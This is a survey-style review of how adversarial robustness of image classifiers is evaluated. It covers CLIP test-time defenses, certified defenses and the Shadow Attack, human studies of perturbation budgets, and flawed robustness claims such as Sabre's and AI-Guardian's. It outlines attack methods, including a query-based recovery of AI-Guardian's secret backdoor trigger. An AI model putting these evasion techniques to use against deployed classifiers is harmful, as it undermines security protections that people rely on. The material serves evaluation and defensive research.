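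The counterattack also had two advantages in this comparison. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker the deployed model's weights but no knowledge of the test-time processing. The attacker therefore knew everything about a fine-tuned network but did not know about the processing that the counterattack depends on. Xing and colleagues also changed the counterattack's settings between the two budgets, from two steps at 1/255 to five at 4/255, which is why the table has two figures for unaltered images. They acknowledge that the number of steps is hard to choose when the attack's strength is unknown.

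In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later compared the counterattack with their own defense, which checks whether an image's embedding changes sharply when a filter removes fine detail. If it does, the defense alters the image to bring its embedding closer to that of the filtered copy. Their default budget is also 1/255, but they repeated the comparison at 4/255 with stronger attacks, namely a longer PGD attack and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives averages over six datasets of general objects.

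| Defense | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | APGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counterattack | 31.9% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| Anti-adversary (reinforces CLIP's first answer) | 53.2% | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| Averaging over cropped and flipped copies | 43.9% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Prompt tuning for each image (R-TPT) | 68.5% | 36.2% | 28.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (FARE) | 66.0% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
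| Nie and colleagues' defense | 69.8% | 78.0% | 66.4% |

The counterattack's accuracy fell from 31.9% to 0.6%, and most of the other test-time defenses also lost more than half of their accuracy. FARE, however, lost barely a point at 4/255 from its 66.6% on unaltered images. When Xing and colleagues attacked their own FARE network directly, its accuracy fell from 51% to 20% at only 1/255. Nie and colleagues therefore probably computed the perturbations on the undefended CLIP and reused them for every defense. If so, the table measures how well perturbations transfer, and it can't show that their defense matches adversarial fine-tuning.

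*Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this procedure as standard for CLIP's test-time defenses and argues that it is realistic, because an attacker can download CLIP but may not know how a particular service processes its images. That threat model is reasonable to study, but accuracy measured under it is not robust accuracy in the usual sense.

The accuracy of Nie and colleagues' own defense also rose, from 69.8% to 78.0%, when the PGD budget quadrupled, although true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Su and Balogh (2025) investigated a similar effect in *ATAC*. Their defense rotates and flips each image, records how the embedding shifts, and uses the average shift to estimate the direction in which the attack moved the embedding. At a budget of 4/255, it scored 80.9% on attacked images and 60.2% on unaltered ones.

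The attack may have helped the defense find the true class. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the true class, so a defense that reverses the push finds that class more easily than it would have without an attack. On a subset of six datasets, the defense scored 81.4% under ordinary PGD and 88.7% when the budget was increased to 127.5/255. Accuracy fell to 54.1% when the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, and to 35.4% when it targeted a chosen wrong class. The highest scores therefore depended on the attack being untargeted and continuing after it had succeeded.

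Su and Balogh also designed attacks that take each defense into account, again at 4/255. On another set of six datasets, the counterattack's accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and their own defense's fell from 76.7% to 7.2%. They describe the 7.2% as "nontrivial robustness". They also report that two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP average 6.8% and 7.6% on those datasets under 10-step PGD. Their defense is still more accurate on unaltered images, averaging 57% compared with about 33% for the fine-tuned models.

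Later papers test larger budgets more often. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) compares defenses under 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255 and finds that the counterattack gives limited protection. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests budgets up to 32/255. It reports that accuracy under attack drops to single digits by 4/255 for averaging over cropped and flipped copies, and reaches zero at 8/255 for hedge defense, an older method that Xing and colleagues had adapted to CLIP.

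Some abstracts still omit the perturbation budget. Xing and colleagues and Su and Balogh both state it in the caption of their main results table but not in the abstract. In their abstract, Nie and colleagues report an 18.1-point gain against APGD without mentioning that it comes from the test at 4/255, while their main table uses 1/255.

### Reasons for choosing a small budget

Xing and colleagues write that the attacker's budget keeps the manipulation "subtle and imperceptible". That justifies a limit but doesn't explain why it should be 1/255. Dziugaite and colleagues found changes of 10/255 barely visible, and the usual ImageNet budgets start at 4/255. Xing and colleagues also follow earlier work on fine-tuning CLIP, which used 1/255. Keeping the same budget makes results comparable across papers, but it also carries over any problem with the original choice.

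Harder datasets are a better reason to use a small budget. A classifier with 100 or 1,000 classes has more wrong answers available, and if every defense scores near zero at 8/255, the results can't be used to compare them. Pang and colleagues halved their PGD budgets when they moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, and Xing and colleagues found that every method they tested had low accuracy at 4/255. Defenders who offer a mathematical proof have another reason, since their proofs may not cover larger perturbations.

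Small budgets are worth including in a test, but defenses may rank differently at larger ones. In Nie and colleagues' results, the anti-adversary defense scores 53.2% at 1/255, compared with 43.9% for averaging over copies. Under APGD at 4/255, it scores 2.7%, compared with 11.5% for averaging.

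## Certified defenses attacked outside and inside the certified radius

Most accuracies in these disputes are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. A certified defense avoids this weakness by proving, for each image, that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, changes the classifier's prediction. Still, in 2020 two teams wrote of "breaking certified defenses", one using changes larger than the certified radius and the other using changes within it.

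### What a certificate proves

Randomized smoothing was the first certified defense to work on full-size ImageNet images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived exactly how much robustness it guarantees. The method builds a smoothed classifier g around an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

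Suppose f assigns the top class to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Then g's answer stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, for example 0.9 into 1.28. Nobody can compute the two shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to count how often the classifier picks it. They use a cautious lower bound for p_A and set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

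Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies as "goldfinch". The lower bound on the "goldfinch" share is about 0.900, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof is based on the least robust classifier consistent with this bound. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, that classifier's "goldfinch" share falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which is about 68% at d = 0.4 and 50% at d = 0.64. Beyond 0.64, another class could win. This radius is small for a photograph, roughly equivalent to changing 1,000 of its values by 5 brightness levels each. The chance that the certificate is wrong because of sampling error is at most 0.1%.

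On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of images, at least 1.0 on 37% and at least 3.0 on 12%. Cohen and colleagues used the dataset's labels to check which answers were correct. A new photograph has no label, and the certified radius does not show whether the classifier's answer is correct.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image that the classifier would label differently, whether or not the current label is right. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula would give it a radius of 0.34 on every image.

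They add, correctly, that a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the image. But if an attacker changed the goldfinch photograph by less than 0.64, the original lies within the certified radius and gets the same answer, so the attack did not change the classification. The certificate gives no protection against larger changes.

### Larger changes that still earn a certificate

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this gap. Their Shadow Attack puts no limit on the norm of the perturbation. It looks for a wrong class ȳ and a change δ that maximize

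$$-L(x+\delta,\bar y)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Dissim}(\delta)$$

The last three terms, weighted by the λ values, are penalties meant to keep the image natural-looking. C penalizes a large average change in any color channel. TV, or total variation, keeps the change smooth by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels. Dissim penalizes unequal changes to red, green and blue, so the attack mostly makes areas lighter or darker.

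The first term, L, is used to obtain the certificate. It is the classifier's loss for the wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. Lowering L moves the image so far into the wrong class that the classifier gives nearly all noisy copies the same wrong label, which increases the certified radius.

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier did not abstain. A stricter version of the attack, which changed all three color channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radii.

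| Images | Noise σ | Radius, unaltered images | Radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The attack paper states that the wrong answers received larger certified radii on average than the unaltered images. That holds for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

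They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies against L-infinity changes. It takes the range of values each pixel could have within the budget, works out the resulting range at every layer, and issues a certificate if no scores in the final range would change the label. On CIFAR-10, two groups of networks each gave a wrong label with a certificate to an average of between 46% and 50% of attacked images at 2/255, and about 33% at 8/255. The same networks gave a correct label with a certificate to a smaller share of unaltered images, 42% to 46% at 2/255 and 28% to 29% at 8/255. These figures come from the paper's table of errors, but its text gives only "roughly 15%" for the attack at 2/255.

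Ghiasi and colleagues tabulate the certified radii but not the size of the perturbations, though the radii imply a minimum size. If two images have different certified answers, their certified regions cannot overlap, so the distance between the images is at least the sum of their radii. Any attack that turns a certified right answer into a certified wrong one must therefore exceed both radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radii add up to about 1.1, more than twice the L2 budget of 0.5 in *RobustBench*. The paper offers printed examples, but no ratings from outside observers, as evidence that these larger changes look natural.

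### Whether "breaking" is the right word

The Shadow Attack does not count as a break if a break must stay within the defender's threat model. Ghiasi and colleagues concede that the attack does not invalidate the certificates, which remain "technically correct". The 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 is also still valid.

Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a real break of a certificate. A certifier published by Leino and colleagues wrongly certified any image whose class scores were all equal. An attacker who knew the network's weights could use gradient descent to find inputs with every score at zero, and the certifier would approve them at any perturbation budget. Those certificates had no basis, because the network's answer is easiest to change when the scores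 are tied.

The better argument for the title is that people may read too much into certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues warn against treating a certificate "as an indicator of label correctness". This is an easy mistake to make, as their own introduction shows when it describes a certificate as a guarantee that the input "is not adversarially manipulated", without mentioning the radius. Cullen and colleagues fear that a company with a "certified" model will see no need for other protection, although the usual certificates are unlikely to cover a simple rotation of the image.

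Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who can see the radius knows that no adversarial example lies within it and can search further out. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), by Cullen and colleagues, describes an attack that uses this information. The attack produced smaller adversarial perturbations than comparable attacks 74% more often and reduced the median size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

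*Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* extends the Shadow Attack by concentrating the change in parts of an ImageNet photograph. It reports imperceptible changes that give the wrong class a larger certified radius than the original class had. If so, the weaker ImageNet results of 2020 reflected a limit of the Shadow Attack, not of forging certificates in general.

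The Shadow Attack defeats a system that trusts a label because its radius is large. But Cohen and colleagues never proposed using the radius that way, so the title presents a possible user mistake as a failure of the defense. "Spoofing", which Ghiasi and colleagues also use, is a more accurate term.

### Changes inside the radius that alter the digit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found a problem that rewording the certificate cannot fix. Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, which assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. As in the 2019 MNIST study with 40 human labelers, they looked for changes that make people see a different digit while the classifier's answer stays the same.

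Their automatic method needs no access to a classifier. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, it takes training images of other digits, slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, and picks the closest match. It then moves every pixel toward that match by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One team member also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

People labeled these images, which were mixed in with unaltered digits, and Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the answers were the same new digit.

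| Images | People agreed on a new digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Automatic, 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, 0.4 | 88% |

People had no trouble labeling the unaltered digits. They all gave the same answer on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a CROWN-IBP network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the automatic images at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had changed their label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would score almost exactly the same. The network failed because it kept the original label, as its certificate guaranteed, on images that people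 now labeled differently.

Tramèr and colleagues call this a break, while accepting that the proof is mathematically correct. They have a stronger case than Ghiasi and colleagues, because every change stays within the certified budget and the answers are wrong by any ordinary standard. The assumption that the original label remains right throughout the budget fails, so the 87% accurately measures agreement with the test set's labels but not the ability to recognize digits.

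These results also change the meaning of earlier MNIST scores. Schott and colleagues' rounded classifier had seemed to show that a network can withstand a budget of 0.4. On the automatically generated images at 0.4 that people saw as a new digit, it agreed with them only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Sharma and Chen's networks had collapsed when trained at 0.4, but Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by using a weaker attack in the first round of training. Their network, with the same design as Mądry and colleagues', kept 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4. Training at that budget is therefore possible, but much of what the network learns is to ignore changes that alter the digit.

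A classifier can do this because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this dataset is an 8, and it remains so under changes of 0.4, though it would be a poor clue for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on rotated and shifted digits. This brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

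Choosing another norm would not solve the problem. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labeled example of each class would be enough to classify any image by finding the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself.

### Whether 8/255 already changes CIFAR-10 images

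For color photographs, Tramèr and colleagues had only other researchers' examples to cite. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print (cat and shower curtain are both ImageNet classes), and changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. Both budgets exceed the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the 8/255 budget directly. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy at that budget under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. The three people then labeled the unaltered versions.

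The human labelers' average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted curves to the results of more than 200 training runs, and the curves also leveled off near 90%.

Of the 2,629 images, 727 were classed as invalid because the labeled object was no longer recognizable. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelers named the object correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most labelers made the same mistake as the network because the attack had added features of the wrong animal or object. The rest were unclear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

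The 90% figure slightly overstates the attack's effect on people, because they also mislabeled some of the unaltered images. Those errors account for perhaps 3 or 4 of the missing 9.5 points. Only three people labeled the images, and all of them belonged to the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, however, and one designed to fool people within 8/255 might produce more invalid images, so 727 probably undercounts the test images that such a budget can make invalid.

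Whether a perturbation misleads people also depends on the network it was computed on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perturbations computed on ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look, while those computed on robust networks misled them more easily. A budget that seemed harmless in tests of weak defenses can therefore become too large as defenses improve.

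*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect in an attack on a defense that Fort had co-designed. The attack was meant to stay within 8/255 of the original image. Because of a coding error, the limit applied to the change from the previous round's output instead, so the total over up to 20 rounds could reach 160/255. The attackers, who included Carlini and Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense, where the attackers had reported nearly zero.

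Some of Fort's correctly bounded attacks also changed what people saw. Most of a lecture audience mistook an altered image of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain. The audience saw only two such images and chose from a short list of answers, so this illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

Small perturbations can evidently shift human judgments toward the correct class as well as away from it. *L-WISE* (2024) used them to help people classify images. As the budget grew, people more often chose the correct class for photographs of moths and close-up images of skin.

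A change can be visible without altering what the picture shows, so asking whether people notice it is a different test. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds looked altered at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The instructions used an image at 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed one.

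### The largest defensible budget

Tramèr and colleagues define a limit for each image x, the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\delta \text{ to a different class}\}$$

A classifier should keep its answer when a perturbation is smaller than this limit, but may need to change it when the perturbation is larger. A single budget for a whole dataset is defensible only if it is below the limit for nearly every image.

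By this standard, 0.4 is far too large for MNIST, and even the usual 0.3 is doubtful. People saw a new digit in about a quarter of the images altered by hand at 0.3. A classifier that answered as people do could therefore keep the original label under every change within that budget for only about three quarters of digits. The best networks score 88% or more. The three-quarters estimate is uncertain because it comes from a small set of images, but further gains at 0.3 are as likely to be a fault as an improvement. The study did not test people at 0.1 or 0.2.

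For CIFAR-10, 8/255 is still usable. The 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, and the best network in that study scored almost 20 points below the resulting ceiling. Two defenses at 60% and 70% can be compared fairly at this budget, but human labelers would need to check a score above 90%. Budgets of 25/255 or more are too large, and none of these studies counted the invalid images at 16/255. ImageNet has no comparable count at any budget, though the shower curtain example is a reason for caution at 16/255, the top of its customary range.

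Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which would allow a larger budget. But their list of invalid images comes from attacks on one network, and an attack on another would make different images invalid. A better choice of L2 length cannot replace human labels either. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) examined altered CIFAR-10 images, including boats with added wheel-like shapes, and found no consistent L2 length at which images become ambiguous to people.

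## Robustness claims at budgets where no classifier can succeed

Showing that an L-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4 can change an MNIST digit required human labelers, but at 0.5 simple arithmetic is enough. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of the middle value, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform gray picture.

A classifier C gives this gray picture g a single answer, which is right only for the images with that label. If class k has nₖ of the n test images, then

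$$\text{robust accuracy}(0.5)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C(g)=y_i\,\big]\;\le\;\max_k\frac{n_k}{n}$$

With ten equally common classes, the limit is 10%. The MNIST test set is slightly unbalanced, which raises the limit to 11.35%, the same accuracy that Sharma and Chen's collapsed networks scored. Answering at random does no better on average, because the expected accuracy on the gray picture is a weighted average of the class shares. The argument doesn't depend on training, architecture or preprocessing, so it covers every defense that has to give an answer. Carlini and colleagues included this limit in their 2019 advice on evaluating defenses.

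### Two images and their midpoint

The gray picture is an extreme case of a more general limit. Take two images x and x′ with different labels, a distance d apart, and let m be their pixel-by-pixel average. In the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms,

$$\|x-m\|_p=\|x'-m\|_p=\frac{d}{2}$$

The classifier assigns m only one label, so at a budget of d/2 it must be wrong about at least one of the two images. If a test set of n images contains q such pairs with no image in common, robust accuracy at that budget is at most 1 − q/n. This limit cannot fall below 50%, because q is at most n/2. The gray image lowers the limit to about 10% because images from all ten classes can be perturbed into it.

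On MNIST, the L-infinity limit has little effect until the budget is almost 0.5. Images of two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so they are almost 1 apart and their midpoint is almost 0.5 from each. A classifier that rounds pixels to black or white could in principle stay accurate at a budget just below 0.5. The midpoint argument therefore does not show whether 0.4 is a sensible budget.

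L2 distances add up over pixels, so the midpoint limit applies at much smaller budgets than the gray one. A purely black-and-white MNIST image is 14 away from the gray image (0.5 × √784). But images of two different digits that differ completely at 81 pixels, and nowhere else, are only 9 apart. No classifier can be right about both at a budget of 4.5, the L2 budget at which Mądry and colleagues reported "quite good accuracy". A handwritten digit covers roughly 150 pixels, so pairs this close probably exist, but how far they lower the limit depends on how many there are.

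### Sabre's accuracy at 0.5

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference, reported accuracy above the gray-image limit. Its defense filters the frequencies in an input and reconstructs the input before classification. The paper's MNIST plot shows accuracy above 60% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, according to Carlini (2024) in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. His attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), reports that GPT-4 read the value at the same budget as about 92.66%. Both values are far above the 11.35% limit.

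A reader can tell from such a figure that the attack failed, without running another one. At most 11.35% of the images can be robust at a budget of 0.5. If 60% survived the attack, then it missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 48.65% of the test images. The fault must lie in the attack or the code around it, regardless of how the defense works. Accuracies measured with the same attack at smaller budgets are also in doubt, although the arithmetic does not show that they are wrong.

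Diallo and Patras reply that the limit is "theoretically sound" but that attacks need not find such perturbations. That is true of the attacks they ran, and the plotted accuracy may well be exact for those attacks. But robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget, and finding the gray picture requires no search. A defender could add it to any attack by classifying one more image.

A second result is impossible for a different reason. A competent attack cannot raise accuracy, but on Speech Commands, a dataset of recorded words, Diallo and Patras reported 83.57% accuracy for unaltered recordings and between 91% and 96% for attacked ones. Carlini's post cites these figures as 83% and 94%. Diallo and Patras explained that their defense removes noise from the inputs and so improves accuracy. Carlini answers that, if so, the unaltered recordings would have been a stronger attack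 than any they used.

### One-line changes and successive repairs

The evaluation code had misused BPDA by applying it to Sabre's filter, which already had a usable gradient, so the attack followed BPDA's substitute gradient instead of the real one. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line. The change did not affect the classifier's predictions, but accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras responded that their first code release was incomplete, and published a new version with a component that their paper does not describe. Carlini quotes a line from the new version that rounds pixel values. The formula rounds to whole numbers when the defense's ε setting is above 0.08, which makes every MNIST pixel black or white, and to one decimal place at smaller settings. Rounding has almost no usable gradient, so this time the attack needed BPDA, which the new code left out. Adding BPDA,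 again in one line, broke the modified defense.

The defenders then said that this repair needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the program chairs for help, but got neither code nor a description. He published the attack on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent him code that changed about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling one of those lines. The final version of the attack paper, dated 1 July 2024, includes the defenders' reply, which appears to be their last public response.

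Diallo and Patras argued that the missing details were not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper had no room for them. Carlini objected that the repairs contradict this, because if the defense needs the extra component to work, the paper should have described it. He is right that the defense needs the component, since the version without it had no robustness left.

No version of Sabre that always gives an answer could reach 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so the long exchange over code also matters less than it seems to. When Engstrom and colleagues broke Adversarial Logit Pairing, its developers could reply that their published accuracy came from other networks, but a similar reply could not explain Sabre's 60%.

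### AI-Guardian and a budget beyond the brightness range

Carlini's post also criticizes an unnamed defense from the 2023 edition of the same conference. The defense is almost certainly *AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023), because *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) attributes the same two implausible claims to that paper.

One claim is that attacks succeed at most about 30% of the time at an L-infinity budget of 2.0, or 2.5 in the later post. The two budgets are equivalent because pixel values range from 0 to 1 and cannot change by more than 1. At a budget of 1, an attacker can replace any image with a genuine image of another class, which an accurate classifier will label as that class. The attacks in the paper succeeded far less often than this swap would. On MNIST, the success rate of one attack fell as its budget grew, from 20% at 0.75 to under 10% at 1.0.

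The other claim is that an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeds less than 15% of the time. Carlini called this "exceptionally unlikely" in 2023 and impossible in 2024. It is close to impossible for MNIST, because almost every digit lies entirely inside that area with only black around it. Pasting the center of a 3 over a 7 therefore produces an ordinary 3, and a classifier that resisted the change would also have to misread ordinary digits.

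AI-Guardian relies on a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular pattern in the input sets off. The defender picks a mask M, a pattern Z and a reshuffling P of the class labels, and trains a network f to label plain images correctly and images carrying the pattern with the reshuffled label. The deployed classifier adds the pattern to every input and reverses the reshuffling:

$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z,\qquad g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

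The backdoor is meant to override any adversarial perturbation. Zhu and colleagues reported that it cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2%. They also listed two limitations, that the trigger must stay secret and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

Carlini chose this defense partly because its reported results had convinced him it was insecure. He assumed an attacker who has the network f and can query the deployed classifier for its raw scores. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code under his direction. The attack recovers the three secrets in turn.

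1. To find the mask, query an all-black image and then 784 copies with one pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores unchanged, the mask hides that pixel.
2. To find the reshuffling, run a short attack on f for each pair of classes. Training has made one wrong class unusually easy to reach from each true class, and that is the reshuffled label.
3. To find the pattern, adjust a guess until a simulated copy of the defense gives the same scores as the real one. The queries from the first step are enough for this.

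An ordinary fixed-budget attack works once the attacker knows the secrets. Carlini attacked the released model on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, a value Zhu and colleagues had also considered. The attack made the model assign 92% of images to the chosen wrong class and reduced its accuracy to 0%. He summarizes this as a fall in robustness from 98% to 8%, where the 8% evidently counts the images that the model did not assign to the chosen class. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fools their defense.

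This second step was necessary because the results at 2.0 showed that the original attacks were faulty but could not show how accurate AI-Guardian was at 0.25, where a robust classifier is possible.

### A large budget that leaves room for success

Even a very large budget can leave it possible for a classifier to succeed. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested a detector on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. This is three times the customary CIFAR-10 budget, and they noted that it often distorts images visibly. Perturbations of that size can also mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. But an attacker can turn two photographs into the same image at this budget only if the photographs differ by no more than 0.2 at each of their thousands of pixel values, which must be rare for photographs of different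 things.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a detector can also reject the gray picture, or any other midpoint, and the rejection counts as a success. It faces a hard limit only when the attacker can reach a genuine image of another class, which takes a budget of d instead of d/2. The detector must then accept the substitute as readily as it accepts other unaltered images.

Yu and colleagues' detector makes two checks. First, it adds random noise and rejects the image if the class probabilities change too much, because many adversarial images sit just across a decision boundary and noise easily pushes them back. Second, it runs its own attack on the image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps, because unaltered photographs tend to lie close to some boundary. An adversarial image that is deep enough in the wrong class to pass the first check should therefore fail the second.

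The table gives the detection rates that *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* reports for ImageNet when the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. The detector wrongly rejects 5% of unaltered images at this setting.

| Attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| C&W loss | 98.1% | 57.0% |

Detection falls as the budget grows, as expected. Against an attacker who also knew the detector, the lowest detection rate at a budget of 0.1 was 49% on ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-10, with 20% of unaltered images wrongly rejected. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of the attacked ImageNet images in the same test. These claims are moderate, and no geometric argument rules them out. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), one reviewer liked the paper but wanted more and stronger attacks before accepting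 its conclusions.

In 2020, a team circumvented this defense and twelve others, keeping to the defense's original threat model. Their first clue was that two versions of the defenders' attack had success rates of 8.5% and over 32% at a budget of 0.1, when the two usually differ by a few points at most. In the code, they found that the defenders' PGD moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of by a fixed step. When a classifier is confident, that gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack hardly changes the image. The detector's second check used the same faulty procedure to count steps.

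Their own attack first runs standard PGD for 100 steps to produce an adversarial image deep inside a wrong class. It then searches the straight line back to the original for a point that withstands noise but is close enough to a boundary to pass the second check. No point on that line is farther from the original than the starting image, so the search stays within the budget. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

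## How accuracy-versus-budget curves are computed and read

Many of these disputes began with two sides quoting accuracies at different budgets. An accuracy-versus-budget curve shows robust accuracy at every budget from zero up to the one where accuracy reaches zero, so neither side has to choose a single budget. Researchers plotted such curves for malware detectors and spam filters before anyone proposed the defenses described above.

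### From spam filters to image classifiers

Biggio, Corona and colleagues used these plots in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, because deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF. They raised the limit on added keywords from 0 to 50 and plotted the share of malicious files each detector missed. A linear detector missed almost all of them after 5 to 10 added keywords.

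In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli did the same for spam filters. Their spammer could change up to a set number of words in each message, by adding words common in legitimate mail or disguising words typical of spam. This budget works like an L0 limit on images. The filters scored a message by adding up the weights of the words in it, so making the most heavily weighted changes first lowered the score as far as the budget allowed. These curves are therefore exact, which is rarely possible for a neural network.

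One study compared eight filters, one for each combination of two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. With no words changed, all eight performed about equally well. As the budget, the number of words that could be changed, increased, their scores fell at very different rates, reaching zero between 30 and 50 words. One filter stayed ahead at every budget, which gave a designer a reason to choose it that the test with no changes had not.

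The same paper contains an early example of curves that cross. The attacker adds malicious samples to the training data of a network intrusion detector, and the budget is their share of that data. One setting of the detector did slightly better than another with no attack, but worse once the share reached about 1%.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these plots "security evaluation curves" and includes one for a robot's vision system that recognizes 28 kinds of object. One version of the system rejects images whose internal features lie far from those of the training images. The curve showed that this defense helped only against small L2 perturbations, so a test at one small budget would have made it look successful. At larger budgets, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like that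 class.

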